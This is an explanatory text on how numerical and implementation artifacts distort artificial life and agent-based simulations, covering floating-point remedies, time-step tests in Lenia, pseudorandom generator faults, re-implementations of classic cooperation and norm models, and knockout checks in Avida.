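The example of the agent with 0.6 units of energy shows how the main remedies differ.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly representable values | Counting energy in tenths gives 6 − 2 − 4 = 0 | Divisions and square roots can still introduce errors |
| Rational arithmetic | The program stores 3/5, 1/5 and 2/5 as exact fractions | It cannot store most square roots and takes more programming |
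| Tolerance window | The agent dies only if its energy is below, say, −0.001 | The programmer must know how large the errors can get |
| Rounding after every operation | 0.39999999999999997 becomes 0.4 again, and subtracting 0.4 gives 0 | The programmer must know how many digits the correct values have |
| Interval arithmetic | The limits on the energy lie on either side of zero, so the program gives a warning | It cannot tell that the correct value is zero |

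The easiest remedy is usually to choose values with short binary forms. Izquierdo and Polhill recommend multiples of 1/1,024 instead of 0.001. They also show how to rearrange the offspring test in Axelrod's model to avoid division and square roots. With whole-number payoffs, even the original formula gave the correct result every time in 1,000 runs.

A tolerance window works when the correct values have clear gaps between them. If the smallest gap is d, a window of d/3 gives the right decision whenever the error in each number is below d/6. In a model where energy always changes in units of 0.2, the window would be about 0.067, which is much larger than the rounding errors. But if energy can take almost any value, a real difference may be smaller than the window and be mistaken for a rounding error, so a carelessly chosen window would introduce a new artifact.

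Rounding can fail to remove an error near zero. Rounding the agent's energy to five significant digits just before the final comparison leaves −0.000000000000000055511 unchanged, so the energy is still negative and the agent still dies. Rounding after every operation prevents this because it corrects the energy after the first subtraction.

In 2003, Polhill and colleagues favoured interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and upper limit for every number. If a run finishes without a warning, every decision in it was correct. They became more doubtful when they applied the method to the Artificial Stock Market. *Lessons Learned from Converting the Artificial Stock Market to Interval Arithmetic* (Polhill and Izquierdo, 2005) reports that after only seven trading cycles the limits were so far apart that the price could have been anywhere from 67 to 87. The real errors seem to have been far smaller.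 In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the agents' total holding deviated negligibly from the correct 30 shares over 250,000 cycles. Polhill and Izquierdo conclude that interval arithmetic may not be the best approach for this model, and that rounding is probably not a significant problem in it.

Interval arithmetic also makes it harder to choose individuals in proportion to their fitness, as many evolutionary algorithms do. Polhill and colleagues give an example with two options, one weighted between 1 and 2 and the other between 2 and 3. The chance of choosing the first could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, and the program has no unbiased way to pick a value in that range. Intervals that reflect only rounding errors would be much narrower at first, but the program would still need a rule for picking a value. Izquierdo and Polhill therefore recommend interval arithmetic mainly as a first check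 to identify the thresholds that are certainly safe. The programmer can then use tolerance windows or rounding on the others.

Polhill and Izquierdo also describe a single line of code that stops the program at its first floating-point error, so a run that finishes is free of such errors. But many models would stop almost immediately, because even dividing 1 by 3 gives an inexact result.

### Halving the time step

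Rounding errors are tiny until a threshold magnifies them, but a long time step can cause large errors directly. To check for this, a researcher runs the model with time step h, then h/2, then h/4, and sees whether the phenomenon persists. All the runs should cover the same simulated time, so the second needs twice as many updates and the third four times as many as the first.

A quantity that decays at a rate equal to its own size shows what should happen. It starts at 1 and should be 0.3679 after one unit of time. Euler's method gives:

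| Time step | Result | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3487 | |
| 0.05 | 0.3585 | 0.0098 |
| 0.025 | 0.3632 | 0.0047 |

Each change is about half the one before, so the results are converging. Sims's twitching swimmers and Cheney's vibrating robots would presumably have slowed down in a test like this.

Evolutionary runs rarely converge so neatly, because a small difference can change which organisms reproduce and therefore how the population evolves. The researcher has to repeat the runs at each step size and compare how often the phenomenon appears, as Izquierdo and Polhill did with the collapse of norms, and adjust anything defined per step. If each organism has a 1% chance of mutating at every update, halving the step doubles the mutation rate per unit of time, and a change in the results may come from the extra mutations rather than from numerical error.

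The test cannot find artifacts that are unrelated to the step size, such as the useless fins on Krcah's swimmers.

*Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of Gliders in (Dis)Continuous Systems* (Davis, 2024) gives a warning example from the Lorenz system, three equations well known from the study of chaos. With one set of parameters and a step of 0.015, the simulation settles into a steady state. Doubling the step to 0.03 produces chaotic motion with a strange attractor, which looks much more interesting but is purely a numerical error.

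### Gliders that need a coarse simulation

Lenia gives this test a harder case. It is a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life, a well-known cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule. Each cell in Lenia has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the program takes a weighted average of the cells around it, K∗A, and updates the cell's value A:

A_new = clip(A + Δt × G(K∗A))

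Here Δt is the time step, and the clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and above 1 with 1. The growth function G is positive when the average is close to a chosen value and negative otherwise. In the rule for Orbium, the best-known Lenia pattern, a cell's value increases when the average is between about 0.13 and 0.17. Orbium is a glider, a pattern that moves across the grid and keeps its shape. People have found some gliders by hand and others with evolutionary algorithms. Artificial life researchers often discuss gliders as simple organisms.

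Apart from the clipping, the formula is Euler's method. Bert Chan, who introduced the system in *Lenia* (2018), expected smaller steps to approach a continuous limit and an imaginable "true Orbium". But Davis and Bongard (2022), in *Step Size is a Consequential Parameter in Continuous Cellular Automata*, found that Scutium gravidus, a small glider under another Lenia rule, persists only when the step is between about 0.245 and 0.978. It vanishes at larger steps, as one would expect, but also at smaller ones. Someone who discovered it at 0.4 would lose it by halving the step to 0.2.

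Step size can also affect behaviour. In a related system, Davis and Bongard started the same "frog" pattern from identical conditions and changed only the step size. The pattern hopped at a step of 0.1, meandered at 0.025 and followed a corkscrew path at 0.0125. A researcher who used only one of these step sizes could easily attribute the movement to the pattern alone.

A finer spatial grid can destroy a pattern just as a finer time step can. In the study plan *Intention to explore the role of discretization in the emergence of self-organization* (2022), Davis reported that the Scutium glider persisted when each cell's neighbourhood had a radius of 13 cells, but not when the same neighbourhood was divided more finely, giving it a radius of 65 cells. The glider also vanished after 410 steps in double precision. Orbium survived both changes.

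Davis then tested 19 gliders in six kinds of system, including a simulated chemical reaction and cellular automata whose rules were small neural networks. Eight persisted at a coarser setting but disappeared at a finer one, and three others tentatively showed the same pattern. The remaining eight behaved as ordinary approximations should. Davis could not predict which gliders would disappear, because similar-looking gliders, and even gliders under the same rule, behaved differently.

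The reassuring half of these results is weaker than it looks. Davis measured persistence in updates, so a run with a very small step covered less simulated time, and the step was usually at least 0.01. Kojima and Ikegami (2023), in *Implementation of Lenia as a Reaction-Diffusion System*, tried Orbium with a step of 0.002, and it disappeared. The two studies are compatible, but Orbium now meets Davis's definition of a glider that depends on coarse simulation. Reaching 0.002 from 0.1 takes almost six halvings, so the usual two would have missed the problem.

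Kojima and Ikegami suspected that Lenia's clipping was responsible. They expected that removing the upper limit of 1 would destroy Orbium and that applying it only occasionally would save it. With a step of 0.002, Orbium instead persisted without the upper limit and vanished with occasional clipping. With a step of 0.1, it needed the limit to survive. Clipping clearly affects Orbium's survival, but the experiment did not confirm their explanation of how.

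They also tested asymptotic Lenia, a variant that needs no clipping. It moves each cell's value part of the way towards a target between 0 and 1, so the value cannot leave that range. A glider in this variant survived at a step size of 0.002. In summarising the evidence, *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) similarly reports that Lenia's gliders tend to vanish as the step approaches zero, while a version without clipping still has gliders, but with different shapes.

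*Existence of Life in Lenia* (Calcaterra and Boldt, 2022) proves that Lenia's simulated paths converge to a unique solution as the step shrinks, so Lenia has a well-defined continuous limit. Without one, the disappearance of a glider at fine steps would mean little. Some of the best-known gliders apparently do not exist in that limit.

### Whether the coarse rule is the real system

One reply is that a glider doesn't have to approximate a pattern in a continuous system. Conway's Game of Life uses discrete cells and time steps, and its gliders aren't considered numerical errors. Davis argues that gliders that depend on coarse settings are likewise real patterns in a particular simulation, and that the simulation's numerical errors are part of the system that produces them.

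The reply is sound if the researcher treats the step, the grid and the number format as parts of the rule. They then become what Galán and colleagues call core assumptions rather than accessory ones, and the glider is no longer an artifact. But the researcher can then claim only that this rule with a step of 0.3 supports the glider, not that continuous Lenia does. Sims could have defended his swimmers in the same way, by treating the energy created by twitching as part of their world's physics, but he wanted creatures that swam under realistic physics.

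The reply is harder to defend when the result depends on the number format. With a step of 0.24, the Scutium glider persisted for 1,024 updates in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps about three decimal digits, but failed in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. At one setting, another of Davis's gliders persisted only in 32-bit arithmetic. The step of 0.24 is just outside the range that Davis and Bongard had found for the Scutium glider, so the format may matter mainly at the edge of that range. Where it matters, a full definition of the system would have to include the number format, and perhaps the order in which the program adds up neighbouring cells. The result then resembles Thompson's circuit, which worked but depended on one corner of one chip.

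The tests did not support another of Davis's suspicions, that gliders would be most stable at the settings where somebody had found or evolved them. Such a result would have fitted the general pattern of selection exploiting its platform, but two gliders that had evolved with a step of 0.1 were more stable at a slightly smaller one. Gliders therefore need testing at other settings even when we know how they evolved.

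### Changing the random numbers

Evolutionary programs also use random numbers to choose parents, mutate genomes and place newborns. These numbers are usually pseudorandom, meaning that a formula calculates each one from the last, starting with a seed.

A simple family of generators shows how the choice of formula can produce an artifact. Each new number is

x_new = (ax + c) mod 2ᵐ

If a and c are odd, the results are alternately odd and even. Suppose a program places a newborn on the left if the number is even and on the right if it is odd. If it draws one number per birth, newborns alternate between left and right, so exactly 50 of every 100 go left. With fair coin tosses, that count would have a standard deviation of 5. If the programmer later adds a second draw per birth, for mutation, every newborn in a run goes to the same side. Over many seeds, about half the populations would spread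 left and half right, which could be mistaken for evidence that small accidents set the direction of evolution.

Coarse random numbers cause a different error. A generator with 32,768 equally likely outputs cannot represent a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the program divides the output by 32,768 and mutates a gene when the result is below 0.00001, only an output of zero qualifies, so the mutation occurs about three times as often as it should.

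New seeds alone cannot correct these faults, because the generator's formula stays the same. A better test is to switch to a generator of a different design and compare the distribution of outcomes over many runs, because individual runs will differ even if both generators are good.

Comparing individual runs after any other change requires more care, because one extra draw shifts every later random number. In their first stock-market test, Polhill and colleagues gave the dividends their own random number generator, so the dividends stayed the same in every version even when rounding changed how many random numbers the agents' genetic algorithms used.

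## Re-implementations that changed a published result

Rerunning a model's original code preserves every mismatch between the code and the paper that describes it. To find such mismatches, someone has to rewrite the program from the published description alone. If the two programs give different results, one of them has a bug, or the description left open a choice that affects the results. Re-implementations have narrowed the claims based on three well-known models of cooperation.

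### Cooperation between agents with similar tags

Biologists usually explain help that disadvantages the helper by kinship or the prospect of help in return. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) proposed a mechanism that requires no memory or repeated meetings. Each agent carries a tag, an arbitrary visible mark such as an accent, and helps agents whose tags resemble its own.

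The model has 100 agents. A tag is a number between 0 and 1, and each agent also has a tolerance, which cannot fall below 0. Both start at random values. In every generation:

1. Each agent meets a fixed number of others at random. Riolo and colleagues call this the number of pairings.
2. At each meeting, the agent donates if the difference between the two tags is at most its own tolerance. The donor loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1.
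3. The program compares each agent with another one at random, and the agent with the higher score leaves an offspring.
4. With probability 0.1, the offspring gets a new random tag. Also with probability 0.1, its tolerance changes by a random amount, typically about 0.01. Any negative result becomes 0.

Riolo and colleagues ran each setting 30 times for 30,000 generations. With three pairings, agents donated in 73.6% of meetings, but with two they donated in only 4.3%.

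In a typical run, tolerant agents give more than they receive, so tolerance soon falls to about 0.02. Then a group of agents with nearly the same tag happens to grow and, because its members help each other, comes to make up 75–80% of the population. Occasionally a mutant appears whose tag lies within the group's tolerance but whose own tolerance is lower. It receives donations and gives few back, so its descendants replace the old group. They share a tag and help each other, and are eventually replaced in the same way. Riolo and colleagues concluded that donating to agents with "sufficiently similar" tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity.

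### Two rebuilds and a rule for ties

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, re-implemented the model twice. When a single re-implementation disagrees with the original, either program could be wrong. The two re-implementations agreed to within half a percentage point, and both gave a donation rate of 42.6% at two pairings, about ten times the published 4.3%. At three or more pairings, both agreed with the original.

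The cause was step 3. Riolo and colleagues wrote that the agent with the higher score leaves the offspring, but two agents can have the same score. Edmonds and Hales tried three ways of breaking the tie:

| Rule for equal scores | 1 pairing | 2 pairings | 3 pairings | 10 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2001 | 2.1% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| A coin toss decides | 5.1% | 42.6% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
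| The current agent wins | 2.1% | 4.4% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| The randomly chosen opponent wins | 6.0% | 49.6% | 73.7% | 79.4% |

The original program evidently let the current agent win ties. The results from runs where donors gave up more points support this. When donors gave up 0.5 points per donation, with three pairings, the published rate was 24.7%. The rebuild gave 26.2% when the current agent won ties and 45.9% when a coin toss decided them.

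When few agents donate, most scores are exactly 0, so ties are common. If a coin toss decides each tie, it sometimes replaces an agent with a copy of another that scored no better. This creates clones, which are agents with identical tags. Clones donate to each other when they meet, so their group can grow. If the current agent wins every tie, agents with equal scores all keep their places and ties create no clones. This is probably why cooperation was so hard to start in the original program.

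The original may not have had a bug. Riolo and colleagues also described step 3 as learning, in which an agent copies another if the other has a higher score. Under that description, the current agent wins ties, so the code matched one of two descriptions that its developers apparently considered equivalent.

The tie rule did, however, produce one artifact, the sharp transition in the donation rate between two and three pairings. Riolo and colleagues highlighted this transition and thought a mathematical model might capture it. When a fair coin toss decides ties, the rate rises more evenly, from 5.1% at one pairing to 42.6% at two and 73.7% at three. They had some warning that the transition was fragile, since they reported that a different copying rule raised the donation rate at one pairing from 2% to 49%.

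### Why the clones had to help

The tie rule made no difference at three pairings, so a re-implementation tested only at that number would have supported the main claim. Edmonds and Hales then deliberately changed the model, and the table shows how each change affected the donation rate. The coin toss decides ties in the first, third and fourth rows. In the second row, the rate was 0 at every number of pairings they tried.

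| Version | 2 pairings | 3 pairings | 10 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt model | 42.6% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| Tag difference must be less than the tolerance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tolerance fixed at 0 | 65.4% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Small noise on copied tags | 3.1% | 4.0% | 12.1% |

Replacing "at most" with "less than" stops agents with a tolerance of 0 from donating to anyone. Such agents are common because tolerances are low and negative values become 0. Under the original rule, they still donate to any agent with an identical tag. Two randomly drawn tags almost never match exactly, so agents with identical tags are nearly always clones that inherited the tag from a common ancestor. Clones therefore have to help each other, and no mutation can produce a clone that refuses.

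Refusing to donate would raise a clone's score by roughly 0.22 if 75 of the 100 agents were clones and each agent had three pairings. Each clone would receive on average 3 × 74/99, or about 2.24, donations from other clones and make the same number, for a score of 2.24 − 0.22 = 2.02. A clone that accepted donations but made none would score 2.24 and would tend to win its comparisons. Under the "less than" rule, agents with zero tolerance can do this, and they take over.

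Clones also explain why the donation rate levels off just below 80%. One offspring in ten gets a new tag, so even if every parent belongs to the dominant group, only 90% of the next generation does. Both agents then belong to it in 81% of meetings (0.9 × 0.9). Edmonds and Hales also counted donations between agents that were not clones and found almost none.

With tolerance fixed at 0, agents help only those with identical tags, yet cooperation is as high or higher. At two pairings it rises from 42.6% to 65.4%. A less tolerant mutant with a slightly different tag cannot exploit a group that helps only exact clones. But when the current agent wins ties, this zero-tolerance model produces no measurable cooperation with six or fewer pairings, because all the initial tags differ, so nobody donates, every score is 0, and no agent is replaced.

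Adding noise to the copied tags is the most damaging change for the original interpretation. At three pairings, the donation rate falls to 4.0%, even though offspring still have tags very similar to their parents' and donation based on similarity should survive. Because the tags no longer match exactly, agents can help their relatives only if their tolerance is above 0, which less tolerant mutants can exploit. Riolo and colleagues had suggested accents and fashions in hats as possible tags, but people do not copy accents exactly.

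Edmonds and Hales narrowed the finding to the claim that compulsory donation to agents with identical tags can establish cooperation if groups of clones can copy themselves exactly. The original result was an artifact rather than a bug, because Riolo and colleagues had openly described both the "at most" rule and the lower limit of 0 but had not recognised that their result depended on them. They claimed too much when they attributed it to similarity.

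### Agents that may refuse

A year earlier, Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt had addressed the same weakness by rebuilding the model and lowering the minimum tolerance from 0 to −0.000001. An agent with a negative tolerance donates to nobody, not even its clones. Over 30 runs with three pairings, the average donation rate was 1.48% instead of 73.6%. They concluded that cooperation was a rule of the original model and not something anyone could infer from it.

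Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod reproduced this result but disputed the conclusion, objecting that the altered model generates refusers too readily. The objection has some merit. If an agent's tolerance is 0.01 and a mutation typically changes it by 0.01, about 16% of mutations make it negative. One offspring in ten has such a mutation, so about 1.6% of the agent's offspring refuse to help anyone, including their own clones.

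They also pointed out that their model does not guarantee cooperation, because donation rates are low when there are few pairings or when donating greatly lowers the donor's fitness. This shows that compulsory donation is not sufficient for cooperation, but Roberts and Sherratt's experiment suggests that it is necessary under the original conditions.

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod also argued in their reply that the population can continue to cooperate even though any single group of cooperators can fail, because new groups replace the ones that cheats have invaded. They reported that cooperation still emerged when they added a separate gene that could switch donation off, although the extent of cooperation depended on many factors. They published no donation rates for that version.

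Other researchers later added such a switch to a rebuilt model. With the original settings, the donation rate was 1.6% if later mutations could turn donation back on and 0% if they could not. When agents met only their two nearest neighbours on a ring and mutations were ten times rarer, the rate rose to 15.7% with the reversible switch but stayed at 0% with the irreversible one. Under the same conditions, it was 86.6% in a version that had no switch but allowed tolerance to fall below 0. Tags may therefore support cooperation in spatially structured populations, depending on how agents can cheat, but the 2001 claim concerned agents that meet at random.

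### Norms that collapse after 100 generations

The problem of equal scores comes up again in Axelrod's 1986 model of norms, in which agents inherit a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. Each of the 20 agents gets one chance to defect per round. The program draws S, the probability that any given other agent sees the defection, and the agent defects if its boldness is higher than S. A defector gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees a defection can punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

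Because agents lose points when they punish, Axelrod added a metanorm, which lets agents punish anyone who saw a defection and ignored it. The punisher again loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. He ran the model five times without the metanorm and five times with it, for 100 generations each. The runs without it ended in different ways, and he concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. The norm was established in all five runs with the metanorm. He argued that metanorms can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

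Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, re-implemented Axelrod's models with and without the metanorm and ran each 1,000 times for a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded from much weaker evidence. With the metanorm, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations but had collapsed in most runs by the end.

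They also gave a mathematical reason to doubt the importance of initial conditions. Boldness and vengefulness have eight levels each, so there are 64 possible strategies and 64²⁰ possible combinations for 20 agents. Mutation can turn any combination into any other in a single generation, so over a long enough run, the share of time the model spends in each combination does not depend on where it started.

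A short calculation shows why an established norm becomes vulnerable. Suppose all the other agents always punish. A defector gains 3 points while the others lose 1 each, which puts it 4 points ahead. Each of the 19 others sees the defection with probability S, so the defector expects to lose 19 × 9 × S = 171S points in punishments, while each of the others expects to spend 2S. The defector's relative advantage is

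4 − 169S

and defecting pays only if S is below 4/169, or about 0.024. Boldness therefore falls until agents hardly ever defect. With no defections to punish, vengeful and forgiving agents score the same, and the level of vengefulness drifts at random. If it is low when a bold mutant appears, nobody punishes the mutant, and its descendants take over. A single vengeful agent cannot reverse the collapse, because it has to pay for punishing almost everyone.

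Galan and Izquierdo then varied the model with the metanorm, using 1,000 runs for each version:

- Reducing the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.001 made the norm collapse sooner and more permanently. They explained that vengefulness can drift further between mutations.
- Dividing the costs of the metanorm by ten made the norm collapse quickly. The original costs were extreme, since an agent could gain 3 points per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish.
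- Replacing Axelrod's selection rule with a tournament between random pairs also made the norm collapse quickly, in nearly every run.
- Raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost all runs.

The formula helps to explain the last result, which looks paradoxical. With a reward of 10, the relative advantage becomes 11 − 169S. Averaged over all values of S, an agent with a boldness of 1/7, the lowest level above 0, loses 1.15 points per round relative to the others when the reward is 3, but only 0.15 when it is 10. Slightly bold agents therefore survive more easily. Their occasional defections expose agents that fail to punish, and the metanorm keeps vengefulness high.

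### Seventy per cent or thirteen

In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues repeated the long runs with their own program. The norm collapsed in 128 of 1,000 runs (13%), compared with the nearly 70% they attribute to Galan and Izquierdo. The difference is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size.

Their explanation concerns generations in which nobody defects. Every agent then scores 0, so the average and the standard deviation are also 0. Axelrod's rule gives two offspring to any agent at least one standard deviation above the average. Taken literally, it gives two offspring to all 20 agents, because each is exactly at the threshold.

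When all the scores were equal, Galan and Izquierdo followed the literal rule, made two offspring per agent, 40 in total, and deleted 20 at random. Each agent therefore had a 24% chance (20/40 × 19/39) of leaving no descendants in such a generation. Mahmoud and colleagues give an example in which average vengefulness drops from 0.71 to 0.55 in one generation. Their own program made a single copy of each agent when all the scores were equal, so only mutation could change vengefulness in those generations.

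Mahmoud and colleagues argue that doubling everyone defeats the rule's purpose of favouring agents with better scores. Galan and Izquierdo's version is closer to Axelrod's wording, but they had warned in a note that his description was ambiguous on this point and that another choice could alter the long-term results significantly. Axelrod did not specify how he kept the population at 20, so his description does not establish which version is right.

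Reducing mutation also did not always hasten collapse. In the version that copies each agent once, 20 of 50 runs collapsed within 400,000 generations at a mutation rate of 0.001, but none did at 0.0001. In sets of ten runs lasting a million generations, collapse was most common at a rate of about 0.005, where it occurred in 80% of runs, though ten runs are too few to locate the peak precisely.

Neither re-implementation found a bug in Axelrod's program. His five runs correctly showed what usually happens within 100 generations, but his claim was too broad if it meant that metanorms protect a norm indefinitely. Galan and Izquierdo point out that he could not have run their experiments on 1986 computers. Their figure of 70% is partly an artifact of how they handled equal scores. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that metanorms can delay the collapse of a norm, for a length of time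 that depends on details Axelrod's theory does not cover.

### Updating every player at once

Martin Nowak and Robert May's 1992 spatial model uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each cell of a grid holds a player who always cooperates or always defects. The players have no memory, yet clusters of cooperators can survive among defectors.

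In the version discussed here, each player plays the game with its eight neighbours and with itself. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, a defector earns b points from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each player then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Nowak and May updated all the players simultaneously.

In *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, Huberman and Glance (1993) objected that most natural systems have no global clock to synchronise them. They recommended time steps so short that at most one player changes in each. When they reran the model this way, the clusters of cooperators disappeared.

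The payoffs along a straight border between cooperators and defectors show how the order of updating can have this effect:

| Player | Score if b = 1.85 | Score if b = 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Defector on the border, touching three cooperators | 5.55 | 5.10 |
| Cooperator on the border | 6 | 6 |
| Defector beside a single converted cell, touching four cooperators | 7.40 | 6.80 |
| Best cooperator near the converted cell | 7 | 7 |

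With b = 1.85, a defector on the border switches to cooperation because a neighbouring cooperator has a higher score. If all the cells update together, the entire row of defectors switches, so the cooperators advance by one row and the border stays straight. If the cells update one at a time, only one defector switches. The defectors on either side then have an extra cooperator to exploit and outscore all the cooperators nearby. They continue to defect, and the converted cell switches back at its next update.

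Defectors can still advance at corners, because a defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 9.25 points, while a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators earns only 9. Simultaneous updating therefore produces shifting patterns in which cooperators advance along straight edges and defectors at corners. When players update one at a time, cooperators lose their only way of advancing.

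With b = 1.70, by contrast, a defector next to a converted cell earns only 6.8 points, so it switches too, and the cooperators can advance one cell at a time. A defector at a corner earns 8.5 points, which is not enough to displace a cooperator with a well-protected neighbour. This calculation covers only simple borders, but it fits the 1994 reply by Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May, who reported that cooperators and defectors can also coexist when interactions occur in continuous time.

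Simultaneous updating was part of the published model, so the cooperation was not caused by a bug. For some payoffs, though, it was an artifact if the claim was meant to cover populations whose members do not update simultaneously. Huberman and Glance's objection was also too broad if it meant that cooperation always depends on simultaneous updating.

Simultaneous updating can also be a reasonable assumption. *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* treats it as a model of populations with non-overlapping generations, and updating in random order as a model of populations with overlapping generations. Annual plants fit the first description better than large mammals do.

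Updating players one at a time can also help cooperation. In the snowdrift game, cooperating is the better choice against a defector. If two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and one refuses to shovel, the other does better to shovel than to stay stuck. According to EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, when players cooperate with some probability, spatial structure promotes cooperation if they update one at a time and inhibits it if they all update at once.

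### A rebuild that could not find the original

Later modellers often specify the order of updating, but this may not be enough for others to reproduce their results. Radax and Rengs (2009), in *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to rebuild a 1998 model by Joshua Epstein. Its agents move around a 900-cell grid, play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, die if their wealth falls below zero and reproduce if it exceeds a threshold. Epstein reported that cooperators came to dominate, with an average of 779 cooperators and 121 defectors in one setting. He emphasised that the agents acted one at a time.

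The first rebuild showed similar behaviour but did not match these numbers, and its populations fluctuated more. Radax and Rengs had no access to the source code, and Epstein did not answer their request. They listed seven choices that might explain the difference, such as when to remove dead agents and whether newborns take their initial wealth from their parents. They then programmed all 128 combinations and ran each 30 times in two settings.

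In the setting above, 127 combinations produced results that differed significantly from Epstein's. Only one combination matched, and it updated the agents simultaneously. This contradicts Epstein's description, so Radax and Rengs did not believe it was his model.

The original may have depended on an eighth choice that nobody listed, or its code may have differed from the description. The test may also have rejected the correct combination by chance, as a test at the 5% level does one time in twenty. The re-implementation reproduced the persistence of cooperation but not the exact numbers, and without the original code nobody can tell whether a bug, an artifact or an omission was responsible.

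### Assumptions that both versions share

People who rebuild a model from its description normally copy its assumptions too. Both of Edmonds and Hales's rebuilds initially forced clones to donate to each other, as the original had. Their close agreement at three pairings showed that Riolo and colleagues had probably programmed the model correctly, but it did not support the claim about similarity. The weakness in that claim appeared only after Edmonds and Hales changed the comparison, or Roberts and Sherratt allowed negative tolerances.

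Edmonds and Hales argue that nobody should trust a simulation that others have not replicated. Their own results suggest that even a successful replication is not enough. The most informative experiments changed a detail that the theory treated as unimportant, such as exact matching between tags, and checked whether the result still held. Designing such a test requires the researcher to suspect the right detail.

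Both re-implementations of the metanorms model kept its assumption that one gene determines how readily an agent punishes defectors and how readily it punishes those who fail to punish them. If these were separate traits, an agent could obey the norm, punish defectors to avoid being punished itself, and leave the burden of enforcing the metanorm to others. Galan and Izquierdo think it unlikely that the norm could last in the long term without this link between the traits. The programs that produced collapse rates of 70% and 13% both include the link, so comparing them cannot show how much the norm's survival depends on it.

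## Controls and theoretical checks inside artificial life experiments

Researchers can test a result without writing a second program. They can run extra experiments on the original platform that should turn out differently if their explanation is wrong. For example, they can disable part of an evolved genome, withhold a reward, remove selection, or compare the outcome with a theory worked out beforehand. These checks use the same code as the original experiment, so they can only expose a fault that affects the check and the experiment differently.

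### Taking apart an evolved calculation

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution can produce a feature that needs many parts. The feature was a calculation called EQU, short for "equals". An organism reads two 32-bit strings and is rewarded only if it outputs a string with a 1 at every position where they match and a 0 at every position where they differ.

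Avida's instruction set contained only one logical operation, NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. Organisms had to combine NAND operations to perform any other logic function. EQU takes at least five, more than any other function of one or two inputs. The platform rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions with extra processor time. The simplest functions doubled an organism's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

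Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could copy itself but performed none of these functions. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. The runs lasted nearly 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's copying speed. Lenski and colleagues then repeated the experiment with some of the rewards withheld:

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
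|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 versions of the reward list, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every version, so it did not depend on any particular simpler function or pair of functions. Lenski and colleagues call the 34% rate in these populations only slightly less than the 46% in the first group, but the comparison is imprecise because the first group had only 50 populations. The data are consistent with anything from no reduction to a reduction of about 26 percentage points.

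The last row supports the paper's main claim, that complex functions evolve by building on simpler ones that are already useful. None of the 50 populations evolved EQU, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, so EQU might occasionally evolve without the other rewards. These populations tried 21.5 million genotypes on average, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward, so they did not lack opportunities. But they tended to have smaller genomes, and in the other populations genomes had usually grown before EQU appeared. Withholding the rewards may therefore have hindered EQU partly by keeping genomes short.

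The same row is also evidence against an easy loophole in the code that checks for EQU. If that code had mistakenly rewarded some trivial output, these populations would probably have evolved it, because nothing else was rewarded. The experiment does not rule out a loophole that organisms can reach only by first evolving the simpler functions.

### Knockouts and reversed mutations

Lenski and colleagues examined one successful population in detail. Its first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and recorded which functions the organism could still perform. Replacing any one of 35 instructions left the organism unable to perform EQU. The organism also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions, as one would expect if EQU had evolved from those functions.

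Avida can record every ancestor of an organism, so they also traced the population's most common final genotype back to the start of the run. The line contained 344 steps at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent, and EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 reduced it.

The mutation at step 110, one of the most harmful, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had this genotype, but one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU. Lenski and colleagues could not tell from the record alone whether the harmful mutation had contributed to EQU or had merely been present when a lucky one occurred. When they reversed it in the organism that performed EQU, the organism could no longer do so. In five of the 23 successful populations, the step just before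 EQU was harmful, and reversing it eliminated EQU in three of those five.

Knockouts can underestimate how much of a genome a function needs. One evolved organism seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, although the researchers' shortest handwritten program used 19. Such a low count could have meant that the platform was rewarding something other than EQU, but closer examination showed that the genome was partly redundant. If either of two instructions can do a job, disabling one at a time makes both look useless. Testing every pair would have exposed this kind of backup, but a genome of 60 instructions has 1,770 pairs, and checking for backups among three instructions would mean testing 34,220 sets.

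A knockout test shows that an organism's own code produces the rewarded behaviour, but exploits also depend on that code, which is a bigger problem for the test than redundancy. The Avida organisms that evolved to recognise Ofria's test environment needed particular instructions to do so. Disabling them would have removed the behaviour, and a researcher who did not know about the fault could have taken this as confirmation of a real adaptation.

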